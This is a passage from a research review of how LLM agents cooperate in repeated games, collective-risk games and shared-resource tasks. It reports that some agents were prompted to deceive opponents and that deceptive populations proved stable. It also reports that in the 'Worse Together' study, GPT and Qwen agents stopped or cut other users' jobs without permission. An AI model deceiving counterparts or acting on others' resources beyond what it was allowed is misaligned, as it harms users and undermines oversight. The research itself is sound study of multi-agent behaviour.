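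In one experiment, agents built on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They played ten matches, and after each one they saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents increasingly wrote simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves rather than its code. If two such programs cooperate for all ten rounds, either player could raise its average payoff by 0.2 per round by submitting a program that defects at the end.

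Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged the payoffs for each pairing of the three types and applied the replicator dynamics. In the prisoner's dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, pure payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

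In the model, the cooperative population in the prisoner's dilemma recovers from a small disturbance. This is direct evidence of dynamic stability, but it covers only two alternative types and uses payoffs estimated from ten runs per pairing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the populations' resting points approximate program equilibria because they used competition among three types in place of a search over all possible programs. They did not calculate ε, the limit on how much a player could gain by submitting a better program.

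Agents that use code to sustain cooperation must also understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not train agents on the payoffs, which they leave to future work, but they cite a study by Hutter in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not converge to cooperation.

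### Cooperation that does not follow the payoffs

Models may cooperate out of habit, in which case their cooperation can be an equilibrium in one game and far from one in another. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a six-player collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

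Each player's fair share is 20. If the other five pay theirs, a player who does the same keeps 20 units, while one who pays nothing keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The gain from paying nothing is therefore

20 − 40p,

which is 16 units at a risk of 10%, and zero or less once the risk reaches 50%. Paying the fair share is an exact Nash equilibrium at high risk, but at low risk the deviation gain is most of what a player would otherwise keep.

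This difference had little effect on the models' contributions. Almost every Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent contributed 2 in every round, whatever the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B also contributed about the fair share at every positive risk, while Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when the risk was zero. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing at a low risk, but not at zero risk. In separate questions, three of the models mostly identified which choice earned more at a given risk, but this hardly affected what they contributed.

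The goal stated in the prompt partly explains this. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from about 20 to 1.4. At a 10% risk, both still contributed about 20. With the added statement, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

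In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 across conditions. This scaling leaves every best reply the same, yet Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its moves at one scale and 91% at another. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied less, from 37% to 45%. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative.

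Sensitivity to scale also differed about twofold between languages within each model. Language may not be the only cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues also found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. This gives little evidence of reciprocity, which the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game depend on.

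Small changes in wording can also make agents more reciprocal. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play 30 rounds against generous and extortionate programs. One model, Qwen3-8B, often compared only the payoffs of a single round, in which defecting always looks better. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt warning that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points.

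The framing of a game can matter more than the choice of model. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study of Western models, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 2% of populations with an equal start when the prompt described the prisoner's dilemma directly, and in 24% when it presented the game as a real-world scenario, such as a trade negotiation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation also differs between providers and between generations of models.

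The role of training data is harder to isolate because none of these studies retrained a model on different text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that strategies such as tit-for-tat are common in training data, whereas the Coin Game requires new ones. Cooperation was stable only in the familiar game, which is consistent with the models having learned to cooperate from text. But cooperative strategies for the Coin Game are also harder to program, which could also explain the difference. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that training models to be helpful and harmless may favour cooperation, and Huynh and colleagues raise a similar possibility, but neither study tested it.

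### Best replies and disturbances

Huynh and colleagues came closest to measuring deviation gains. They placed one model with five scripted partners and found its best reply by checking every possible sequence of ten contributions. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply was to pay the fair share.

Some mistakes greatly reduced a model's payoff. When its partners each contributed their fair share, Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the group 2 units short. With a 90% risk of loss, it then kept 2.2 units on average, when one more contribution would have left it with 20. These tests measure how much a model could gain against fixed partners, not the deviation gain in a group of models that respond to one another. For Gemini's groups, however, the formula above gives a good estimate of that gain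 because Gemini's play was so regular.

A second test replaced one member of a group with a different model. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 agents did better with the same newcomer because they usually contributed more than necessary. This is not an equilibrium, since any member could contribute less without the group missing the target, but the surplus protected the group. Gemini groups had no surplus at high risk, where they played an exact equilibrium.

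Huynh and colleagues also simulated rare newcomers that used one of the other models and either took over the population or died out. In a population of six that played as one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute slightly less than the others. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. A model that contributes less always does better than the other members of its own group, but in a larger population it also competes with members of groups that reached the target.

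This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups cooperate less, because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept the groups at six. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and co-authors in which cooperation among evolving prompts collapsed when selection acted on individuals but persisted when it acted on groups. The invasion test Huynh and colleagues ran is more demanding than one that stops at the first takeover, but its newcomers came from only five models, and none wrote a strategy to exploit the residents.

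Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the partner's strategy partway through individual matches. When a cooperative partner began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. This recovery is not evidence of stability, because renewed cooperation would be a mistake against a partner that kept defecting. Singh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the models adapted faster than people, and only ten people took part. In their tournament against 240 established strategies, language models did about as well as the best of them, but this does not show that copies of a model would be in equilibrium with one another.

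### One agent per user

Agents that share a resource can do badly even when none of them tries to exploit the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with a team of agents serving one user each. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios involving shared budgets, calendars, bookings and software releases.

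In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission, but the group usually scored higher when they did. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let Claude teams outscore the single agent when there were four or eight users.

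Instructions had a similar effect in a simulated clinic, where agents had to book urgent patients and move routine appointments. Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient on time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. With stricter booking instructions, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. The patients' needs and the available appointments had not changed, so conflicting incentives alone do not explain the original shortfall.

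Paliskara and colleagues measured the group's results but not whether a user would gain by leaving a shared agent and sending their own, which is the deviation gain that matters when users can choose. A shared agent could produce the best total and still lose users who expect a personal agent to get them a larger share.
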